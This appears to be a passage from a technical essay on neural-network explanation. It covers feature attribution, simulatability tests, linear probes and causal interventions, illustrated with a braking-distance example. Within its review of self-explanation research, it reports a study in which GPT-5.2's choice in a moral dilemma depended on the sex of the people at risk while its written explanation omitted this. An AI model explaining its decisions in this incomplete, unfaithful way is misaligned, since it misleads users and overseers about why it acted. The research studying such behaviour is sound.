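For an image classifier, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. Many systems have no natural baseline, so people who use SHAP often average over a dataset instead. They then have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three options. Users can set the absent inputs to a single baseline value, draw them at random from the data regardless of the values of the inputs that are present, or draw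 them only from cases that match the inputs that are present. The last two options are sure to agree only if the inputs are statistically independent.

Suppose the braking network also receives a signal that the windscreen wipers are on, and ignores it. If we replace absent inputs at random, the wiper signal gets a score of zero. If we draw the replacements only from matching cases, it will usually get a nonzero score, because wipers are a sign of rain and rain affects the expected stopping distance. Random draws are therefore better for finding out which inputs the network responds to, while matching draws are better for finding out which inputs carry information about the result.

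Averages can also hide the sensitivity that a user cares about. Létoffé and colleagues describe a system with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second input is 1 and −0.5 if the second input is 0. When both inputs are 1, changing only the first moves the output to 1.5, and changing only the second has no effect. Yet the Shapley scores for this case are 0 for the first input and 0.25 for the second.

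The arithmetic is correct. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning that the first input is 1 raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. But for someone who already knows that the second input is 1, learning that the first is also 1 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The scores show how an observer's expectation changes as the inputs become known, not what would happen if somebody changed them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* concludes that val(S) needs a different definition. *The Explanation Game* (2025) shows that one can set the scores almost at will by adjusting a system's outputs in regions that have no bearing on the prediction.

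### Local lines, averages and variance

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed LIME in 2016. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and the method answers the question of which simple function best imitates the system near one input. It makes up many inputs zₖ, runs the system on them, and fits a straight-line formula by minimising

Σₖ πₖ [F(zₖ) − a − b·zₖ]²

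The weight πₖ is larger for inputs closer to the original, and the slopes b are the explanation. In practice, LIME also limits how many inputs the formula uses.

The result depends on how wide a range the made-up inputs cover. For the car on a dry road, the derivative implies an extra 4.2 m of stopping distance for each drop of 0.1 in friction. A line fitted to friction values spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 gives 4.7 m, and a line fitted from 0.2 to 1.2 gives 6.2 m, because stopping distance rises more steeply when friction is low.

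Partial dependence is about a whole dataset rather than one case. It answers the question of how the average output would change if every case had the same value of one input. We set input j to the value t in all N records, leave the other inputs alone, and average the outputs:

PDⱼ(t) = (1/N) Σₖ F(t, the other inputs of record k)

Partial dependence can include combinations of inputs that never occur. Suppose drivers slow down in the rain, so that half the records are of cars at 10 m/s on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.35, and half are of cars at 30 m/s on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.7. Partial dependence at 30 m/s averages over both roads, although no car in the records went that fast on the wet one. Its slope there is 6.6 m per m/s, the average of 4.4 on the dry road and 8.7 on the wet one. A network trained on these records could output nonsense for a car at 30 m/s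 on the wet road.

Accumulated local effects avoid this problem. At each value of the input they use only the records near that value, and they add up the local slopes from a starting value t₀:

ALEⱼ(t) = ∫ from t₀ to t of E[∂F/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = s] ds − constant

At 30 m/s all the nearby records are from the dry road, so the slope is 4.4 m. This describes the driving in the data well, but not what happens when a driver fails to slow down in the rain, where the slope is 8.7 m.

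Engineers often use the variance-based indices of the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. These treat the inputs as independent random quantities and answer the question of how much of the variance in the output Y is due to each:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Sᵢ measures the effect of an input on its own, and Tᵢ also includes its interactions with the other inputs. If speeds are spread evenly from 10 to 30 m/s and friction from 0.35 to 0.7, speed alone accounts for 85 per cent of the variance, friction for 12 per cent and their interaction for 3 per cent. If speeds range only from 18 to 22 m/s, friction accounts for 75 per cent and speed for 24 per cent. Whether speed is the most important input therefore depends partly on how much speeds vary in the traffic.

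### Scrambling the network

All these choices assume that the attribution depends on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the largest attributions. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. If a map looks the same in either test as it did for the normally trained network, it can't be explaining what that network learned.

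Maps made with plain gradients changed when the weights changed, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of a late layer. But guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps whatever the weights were. People had found these maps convincing, perhaps because they traced the outlines of objects, though an edge detector makes very similar pictures without a trained network.

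The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. As they randomised the layers, the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once, but a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks had been randomised. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged slope by its brightness, so the image stays visible even when the slopes are noise.

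*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks where each picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but not the general warning that an attribution can look sensible to people without depending on anything the network has learned.

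### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. One of their networks predicted from seven inputs whether a defendant had a high risk of reoffending. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more about a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same positions.

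Some disagreement between attribution methods is expected because they measure different quantities. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, measure slopes. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input estimate how much each input contributed. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods within each pair agreed well, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two attributions is correct, and that researchers should publish their baseline and other choices along with the scores.

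That advice will not remove all the difficulties. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the input that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one input, a person's age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Among those whose predicted class stayed the same, SHAP's attributions shifted substantially for 45 to 94 per cent, depending on the set-up. The classifier's probabilities may have changed too, so the shift isn't necessarily an error, but it would puzzle someone who saw only the class and the explanation.

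Retraining causes a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider inputs that are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Two training runs on the same data may produce one system that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A ranking of the inputs then can't be both faithful to each system and stable under retraining, unless it allows ties. Caraker and colleagues proved this in the proof-checking language Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 systems and accepting ties. This gives a steadier picture of what the data support, but the average might not describe the one system that a bank uses. The sensitivities of any one trained system are still definite.

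### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever one system's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, the attributions for that system are the same weighted sum of the attributions for the other two. People use such attributions to infer how a system behaves near a given input, for instance whether a slightly higher speed would lengthen the stopping distance. In the worst case, no rule for drawing this inference does better than random guessing. The rule's chance of correctly answering yes and its chance of correctly answering no then add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

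The reason is easiest to see when only one input changes. Two networks might both predict braking distances of 29.1 m at 20 m/s and 35.2 m at 22 m/s on a dry road. One follows the braking formula, while the other has a kink that makes its distances get shorter just above 22 m/s. With 20 m/s as the baseline, completeness requires the method to credit speed with 6.1 m in both networks. That number doesn't show that going slightly faster than 22 m/s lengthens the distance in the first network and shortens it in the second.

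The theorem assumes the systems under consideration are varied enough that we can change a function far from the input without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the user is asking about. It doesn't apply if we know the function is a straight line, since dividing 6.1 m by 2 m/s then gives the slope everywhere.

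The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every network, and networks trained on real data may behave better than the worst case. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete but do give the slope at a point. Most importantly, a user with a specific question can still run the network several times near the input and look at the results, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues misstate the theorem when they describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

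*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) helps explain when attributions can be trusted. It considers methods that are complete and linear and that give no credit to inputs that never affect the output. For a smooth function, the attributions must equal the slope times the change in each input, plus a remainder. If the method also doesn't overreact to small changes in the function, the remainder is small whenever the function is nearly straight. Such methods are therefore fairly safe for gently curved functions and become riskier as the curvature grows. Taimeskhanov and Garreau think completeness is too restrictive and propose dropping it. In the simplest version of their approach, the attributions are partial dependence.

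All these results limit what a single score per input can convey. They don't show that a network's sensitivities are unknowable, and they have no bearing on whether the network contains a model.

### The same function with different workings

If someone recorded a system's output for every possible input, they would know every sensitivity exactly, without having to choose a baseline or take an average. But they still wouldn't know whether the system has an internal model.

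Two short programs can calculate braking distance in different ways. The first divides the car's energy per kilogram, ½v², by the friction force per kilogram, μg. At 20 m/s on the dry road, this is 200 divided by 6.87, or 29.1 m. The second multiplies the time the car takes to stop, v/(μg), by its average speed, v/2. This is 2.91 s times 10 m/s, which is also 29.1 m. The programs agree for every speed and every road, so they have the same gradients, Shapley values and Sobol' indices, even though the first contains a quantity that stands for energy and the second contains one that stands for time.

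A lookup table can produce the same outputs, but with speed and friction stored as 32-bit numbers it would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. A network with a few thousand weights can't store that many answers, so if it were accurate everywhere, it must have learned a method much shorter than a list. This conclusion depends on the network's size as well as its outputs, and it doesn't show whether that method uses energy, time or something else.

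Many attribution methods, by design, can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues require that such networks always receive the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that credit for an output should not depend on how a network computes it. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the requirement, and so does SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not, because they pass scores back through the layers by rules that depend on how the network is built. Their scores can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function. Such a difference shows that the calculations are arranged differently, but it doesn't show whether either arrangement represents anything in the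 world.

Agreement on a dataset is a much weaker condition than having the same function, and classifiers that agree in this way can have different SHAP rankings. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied pairs of classifiers that gave identical predictions on 24 datasets, and found that their SHAP rankings differed substantially in 35.4 per cent of comparisons. The rankings differed especially often between decision trees and linear classifiers. The paired classifiers agreed only on yes-or-no labels for the cases in the data. They could still differ in how close each case was to the boundary and in what they would predict for other cases, and SHAP's calculations draw on such differences. The finding is therefore consistent with a point Thackshanaramana also notes, that SHAP values depend only on the function and the distribution of the inputs.

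Sensitivities can still be evidence against a claim about a network's internals. If someone claims that a network predicts stopping distances using a correct internal model of friction, but the predicted distances get shorter as the road gets wetter, then either the model is wrong or the network isn't using it properly. Correct sensitivities are much weaker evidence for such a claim, because many different mechanisms would produce them.

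A defender of the explainability criterion can accept all this and reply that it asks for an explanation of the sensitivities, not just a list of them. That is fair, but the explanation then has to draw on something besides inputs and outputs. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could have studied their network's answers to all 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 without finding out that it worked by rotating angles.

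## Whether people can predict the output after an input changes

It is hard to check whether an explanation of a network is correct, because the checker would already have to know how the network works. Researchers therefore often test explanations indirectly, by measuring whether they help people predict what the system will do. Simulatability is the degree to which people can make such predictions, including after an input changes. Measuring it is the closest thing to a practical test of the explainability criterion.

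People can predict an output well without being able to explain it, for example by memorising the rule that braking distance grows with the square of speed. Bad predictions are therefore better evidence that someone lacks an explanation than good predictions are that they have one. If an engineer claims to know why a network's output changes as it does, but can't say whether lower friction will raise or lower it, we should doubt the claim.

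### How researchers test it

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests a strict definition under which a person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and weights to the output in a reasonable time. The braking formula easily meets this definition. Freeborn's doughnut network has 4,481 weights, so at ten seconds for each weight a single output would take about twelve hours. Lipton points out that a formula with thousands of terms could be harder to work through than a compact network. A large model can also require few steps for each prediction. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and one with a million possible endings may need only 20 questions for any one case, so a person could follow each prediction without being able to take in the whole tree.

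Working through a calculation is also different from foreseeing its result. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two tasks that need no access to the weights. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to give the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change to produce a different one. For example, how much slower would the car at 20 m/s have to go to stop in 20 m instead of 29.1 m? (About 3.4 m/s.) Later researchers mostly turn this second task round, so that they change the input and ask for the new output. A typical test goes like this:

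1. The researchers show a person an input and the system's output for it.
2. They change the input and record the person's prediction of the new output.
3. They repeat this with an explanation, either with other people or in a second round with the same people.
4. They run the system on the changed inputs and count the correct predictions.
5. They subtract the score without the explanation from the score with it.

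The subtraction matters because people can often guess well without help. They must also predict what the system will do, even when the system is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, counts a prediction as correct if it matches the classifier's choice, so a birdwatcher who named every bird correctly would still mispredict the classifier whenever it made a mistake.

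*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that the test has no standard version. Its survey asked people for a formula's output and, separately, how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The second question is almost exactly about how sensitive the output is to the input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods on text and tables of data, and only two clearly helped. LIME helped when the data were in tables, and a method called Prototype helped when the test involved changed inputs. People's opinions of how good the explanations were did not predict which ones helped.

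### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on whether seeing a system's workings helps. The system priced apartments on the Upper West Side with a simple formula that multiplied each input by a coefficient and added the results. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight.

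The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups saw one of the formulas with its coefficients, two saw only a formula's prices, and one had no formula. After ten practice apartments, the participants with a formula guessed what it would predict for twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. For the ordinary apartments, both formulas gave the same prices when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

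People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so anyone who remembered those two numbers knew how much another bathroom would add to the price. But people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups, behind even those who saw no coefficients. They had everything they needed to calculate the price exactly, but eight coefficients seem to have been too many to use.

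Being able to predict the formula's prices didn't help people notice its mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as large.

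In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the formula, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people busy with the coefficients overlooked the bathrooms. They also noticed that people without the coefficients wrongly assumed the formula would allow for the strange layout. These people predicted that the formula would give a lower price than it did, which may have moved their own estimates closer to a sensible price.

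The participants were members of the public using one formula, and experts might do better. The researchers had designed the odd apartments by looking at the coefficients and seeing that the formula would overvalue bathrooms, so transparency did help people who were looking for a mistake to find one.

### Language models that explain themselves

Showing people all the weights of a large language model isn't useful, but the model can write an explanation of its answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether people who read such an explanation could predict the model's answers to related questions. Readers disagreed about what an explanation implied, so they were asked to predict an answer only if the explanation logically settled the new question.

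Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison without explanations. They asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions after changes to the wording.

| Change to the question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantifier | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
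| Related word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Added background | the animal is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Reversed assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| New question by a language model | | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | | 61% | 63% |

Overall, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 with the explanations, a gain that could easily be chance. Yet the explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When the new question reversed an assumption, people did worse than random guessing, with or without an explanation.

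Results for newer systems look more encouraging, though the predictors in these studies are other language models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. A system might judge from a patient's age, cholesterol and other details whether the patient has heart disease, and then judge a patient who differs in one or two of these. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

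gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation and 80 per cent with one, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent. The gains from the 18 systems' explanations ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Its choice depended on the sex of the people at risk, which its explanation had left out.

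In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in response to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Few people would have predicted that renaming the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would reduce this to 1 in 30.

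They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a system's behaviour, with or without tools that read the system's internal activity. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools' output almost always covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool describes the activity in words, and its descriptions stated that the edited part caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. So accurate information about a network's internal activity does not always help with predicting how its output will change.

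### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many recent studies use language models as predictors, or simulators. *ConSim* (2025) automated the whole procedure. A simulator is given a description of the task and examples of the system's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the system's outputs for new cases.

A simulator can often do the task itself and ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the *ConSim* tests with systems that sorted texts, for example biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. They chose test cases half of which the system got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. But simulators given the task description and category names, without any examples or explanations, scored above 70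 per cent on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the system's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

Explanations added little to these scores, and their content seemed to matter little. When the task was to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation linked dentists to words such as "teeth", while another's gave academic words such as "professor" as evidence against the label. Simulators averaged 71.2 per cent with either explanation.

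Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 0" stops simulators from doing the task directly, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues invented a dummy explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method of the same type. Instructing simulators to predict the system's answer rather than the correct one may not solve the problem either. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its simulator that predicting the correct answer will not work, because the system is often wrong. But when Poché and colleagues told their simulators to imitate the system, scores generally fell. Their simulators were fairly small and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might follow such instructions better.

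When a language model acts as the simulator, its raw score therefore reveals very little about an explanation. The gain over a test without explanations is a safer measure, since the simulator can do the task itself in both tests, but an explanation can also raise the score by helping the simulator with the task. Hong and Roth (2026) tested for this effect in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Step-by-step reasoning from the language model Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 percentage points, but it also improved predictions of other systems' answers by 18 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated system that had given the same answer, and about nine-tenths of the gain remained.

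The last tenth may come from something a system can convey about itself that others can't. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained two small language models to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own.

It is also doubtful that simulators resemble the people they replace. In Hong and Roth's study with 28 people, a language model made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60 per cent of the time, while two coin tosses would agree 50 per cent of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points, but they raised the average accuracy of the stronger of two simulators by about 15 points and that of the weaker one by about 30. This comparison is rough because the simulators' averages cover more systems and questions. Still, the explainability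 criterion is about what people can explain, and the simulators' scores are a poor guide to that.

### What a high or low score means

Even a perfect test of whether people can predict a system's outputs wouldn't show whether the system has an internal model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". Anyone who knows the rule can predict every refusal, but nobody would say the rule contains a model of what is dangerous.

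A system can have an excellent model and still not meet Lipton's definition. A weather simulation represents the air about as explicitly as any internal model could, but as Richardson found, working through the calculations by hand takes far too long.

People, like Poché and colleagues' simulators, can predict a system's outputs from knowledge of the subject alone. Anyone who can add can predict the modular-addition network's answers without having heard of its rotating angles. The more accurate a system is, the easier this becomes, and the less we can learn about the system from a good score.

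The score can also change while the system stays the same, because it depends on who makes the predictions and how long they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast someone making a decision at a patient's bedside with a scientist who can spend days studying a system. The score also depends on the inputs. People's accuracy in predicting GPT-4's output ranged from 36 to 82 per cent, depending on how the researchers changed the question. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the average gain was 6 per cent on moral dilemmas and 43 per cent on diabetes. If having a model meant passing a test like this, a system could gain or lose its model when researchers chose different questions.

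A defender of the explainability criterion can reply that the test only needs fixed conditions. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human abilities are limited enough that estimates of it should differ by no more than a few orders of magnitude. For the braking network, the defender could specify brake engineers with a week's training on the system, five minutes and a calculator for each question, speeds up to 50 m/s and a margin of 5 per cent. The test could include many cases where the network is wrong, so that knowing the physics wouldn't be enough to pass. Different laboratories could then repeat the test and expect similar results. A driving test also depends on the choice of roads and examiners, but it still measures driving ability.

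This is a good reply to the charge that the score is arbitrary, and a car maker would have good reason to want such a score. But the same engineers would pass with the lookup table, which has no internal model of braking. If they failed with the network, we couldn't tell from the score whether the network had no model or had one that takes more than a week to learn.

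## Finding a model inside a network: probes, interventions and the risk of trivial mappings

Researchers have to look at the network's internal activity to tell these two cases apart. They can search it for numbers that represent a feature of the target, then change those numbers and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues base their definition of a world model, their term for an internal model, on this kind of search.

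### The definition step by step

The definition connects six things, and the braking network has all of them:

- The world (W) is a real car on a real road.
- The observation function (α) turns the world into data. Here it consists of a speedometer and a sensor that estimates friction.
- The input (X) is the data, such as a speed of 20 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.7.
- The internal activity (Z) is the list of numbers in one of the middle layers. The part of the network before this layer is f₁, and the part after it is f₂.
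- The output (Y) is the stopping distance, 29.1 m.
- The simplified world state (M) keeps only a little of what is true of the car. Here it could be a single number, the energy of motion per kilogram, which is v²/2.

Two routes lead from the world to M. The first is a function φ that takes the real car and returns v²/2. The second goes through the network: observe the car, run the network as far as the middle layer, and apply a function g to the activity there. The network contains the model M if both routes always give the same answer:

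φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

For the car at 20 m/s, both should give 200. Networks rarely compute anything exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

The function g is usually a probe, a simple function that researchers train to read some property of the target from the activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the layer by a coefficient and adds up the results and a constant, so g(z) = w·z + b. Researchers fit the coefficients to cases where they know the right answer and then test the probe on other cases.

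Both φ and g have to come from classes of simple functions that the researchers choose in advance. Without this rule, anyone could pick an arbitrary g, run the network, and define φ as whatever came out, so every network would have a model of something. A complicated g can also perform a computation that people then credit to the network. For example, a probe that can square numbers can compute v²/2 from a layer that encodes only the speed.

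The definition requires the network to represent only the current state of the world. The network doesn't have to work out what would happen if somebody acted on that world. This puts the requirement at the level of a map on Andreas's spectrum, which runs from lookup tables to simulators.

### What the further conditions exclude

Some networks meet this definition for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

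A model is learned if no function as simple as the probe could compute it directly from the input. Over whole-number speeds from 0 to 50 m/s, a linear function of the speed v alone accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in v²/2. A linear probe that did only as well using the network's activity would therefore be no evidence that the network had learned v²/2. But at 20 m/s the linear function gives 296 instead of 200, so a linear probe that is accurate at every speed must be using something the first layers have computed.

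A network's input can contain much more information than people expect. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, five successive measurements of just one quantity are usually enough to recover a smoothly distorted copy of that state. A network that predicts the next measurement may therefore hold the full state only because it passed on what was in its input. Language models raise the same problem. Researchers have found linear representations of the world's geography in their activity, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough geographical information. Li and colleagues conclude that more work is needed to show that the language models learned these representations.

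A model is emergent if no simple function could compute it from the output. This excludes models that the task requires, such as a representation of sentiment in a network trained to output sentiment. If engineers trained the braking network only on the dry road, v²/2 would always be 6.87 times the stopping distance, so finding it near the output would be no surprise. With several roads in the training data, the stopping distance alone no longer determines v²/2. A distance of 58.2 m could mean a v²/2 of 200 on the wet road or 400 on the dry one. Many AI researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

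A model is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way. This rules out information that the network carries but never uses. For example, a middle layer could hold a perfect model in half of its numbers while the later layers use only the other half. A probe would still find the model.

Causal completeness is stricter because it requires M to determine the whole output. The quantity v²/2 isn't complete on its own, since the distance also depends on friction. The pair v²/2 and μg is complete, because dividing the first by the second gives the distance. Li and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a complete model inside ChatGPT, but they think one could be found for small artificial tasks such as modular addition.

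A local model holds for only some states of the world. The braking network might use v²/2 for dry roads and stored distances for wet ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model that researchers had tuned on descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Probes could read the state of that setting from the model's activity, but nobody had evidence that the same representation had any effect when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

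### Changing 200 to 242

Suppose a linear probe reads 200 when the car is going at 20 m/s on the dry road. At 22 m/s it should read 242. To test whether the later layers use this quantity, we can keep the input at 20 m/s and change the activity until the probe reads 242. The smallest change that does this is

z′ = z + 42w/|w|²

where w is the probe's list of coefficients. We then run the rest of the network from there. If it divides this quantity by μg, the output will move from 29.1 to 35.2 m, exactly as if the car had been faster. If the output stays at 29.1 m, the probe has found something that the network doesn't use.

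The size of the movement matters as well. Imagine a network that has memorised the table, with a separate unit in its middle layer for each of the 969 cases. The unit for the current case is at 1 and the others are at 0, and the output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by that unit's stored distance. A linear probe can read v²/2 perfectly from this layer by giving each unit the right coefficient. But if the friction values run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05, changing the reading from 200 to 242 would raise the output by 11.7 m, to 40.8 m, and would add the same 11.7 m on every road. The probe alone would have suggested that the network has a model of energy, but the intervention shows that it doesn't.

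Interventions can also distinguish systems that agree on every input, such as one that computes braking distance through energy and one that computes it through time. For the slower car, the second system's activity would encode a stopping time of 2.91 s and an average speed of 10 m/s. If we replace only the time with the faster car's 3.20 s, the output is 32.0 m. To get the faster car's braking distance of 35.2 m, we must also raise the average speed to 11 m/s.

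None of this requires explaining how the first layers compute v²/2 or how the later ones divide by μg. An engineer who got 35.2 m, and equally good results at other speeds and on other roads, would have strong evidence of an internal model even if much of the network remained unexplained.

### The sentiment neuron and the Othello network

Li and colleagues' main example is a 2017 network that Alec Radford and other researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one of its units matched the best methods of the time at predicting whether a review was favourable. The probe here is very simple, since it just reads one number. The world state M is the reviewer's mood, and φ is the judgement of a person who reads the review and labels it.

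The researchers then intervened by holding the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At one setting the network produced text that people judged negative, and at another it produced positive text. The unit therefore seems to be part of a causal model, one that is emergent because nobody had trained the network to report sentiment. The model is far from complete, since a review's sentiment rarely determines the next letter. In a later paper, researchers questioned how much the unit contributes to the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues find that paper's results unclear.

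In 2022 Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others studied a more demanding case, a network that predicts the next move in Othello from the list of moves so far. Each move can flip the colour of discs already on the board, so the list doesn't directly show which player holds a square. Probes could still read the state of the board from the network's activity, though their accuracy varied between layers.

The researchers then edited the activity so that the probes read a different position from the real one, and the predicted next moves changed to fit the new position. Editing a single layer worked to some extent, and editing several worked better. Li and colleagues think this is because they edited only the activity for the latest move, so information about the real board could still reach later layers from the activity for earlier moves.

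The Othello experiment is better evidence of a model than the sentiment result. A network can roughly guess sentiment, which is a single quantity, by detecting little more than words like "awful". A board position has many parts, and after edits to the Othello network's internal state, its predictions of legal moves matched the edited position even though that position contradicted the moves it had been given.

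Later investigations found that the network uses various brittle heuristics as well as its internal representation of the board. These rules of thumb work for many positions and fail for others. Li and colleagues take this to mean that a network can have a model that explains only part of what it does. Mistakes therefore don't prove that a network lacks a model, and a network may be unreliable even if a probe finds one.

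### Probes that can read anything

All these results depend on keeping the probe simple, because a probe with enough freedom can find patterns in noise. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which measure this by testing how well the same kind of probe can learn something the network has no reason to represent. For the braking network, we could give each of the 969 cases a random number and train a probe to read it. If the middle layer has 64 units, a linear probe should account for only about 7 per cent of the variance in the numbers. With 969 separate units, the probe would fit every number perfectly, so we could not trust its results.

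Another control keeps the probe but replaces the first part of the network with a random function. Li and colleagues suggest this for cases where the activity contains many more numbers than the input, which gives a linear probe more values to combine. This would be a hard test for the braking network. The outputs of units in a random layer bend at different values of v, so a linear probe could probably approximate v²/2 fairly well even if the network were untrained.

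Other researchers suggested reporting a probe's complexity along with its accuracy, or favouring probes with short descriptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the field never settled the matter. Many researchers moved on to interventions, hoping these would show what a network really uses.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of such interventions. It compares a network with an algorithm whose steps produce named intermediate values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

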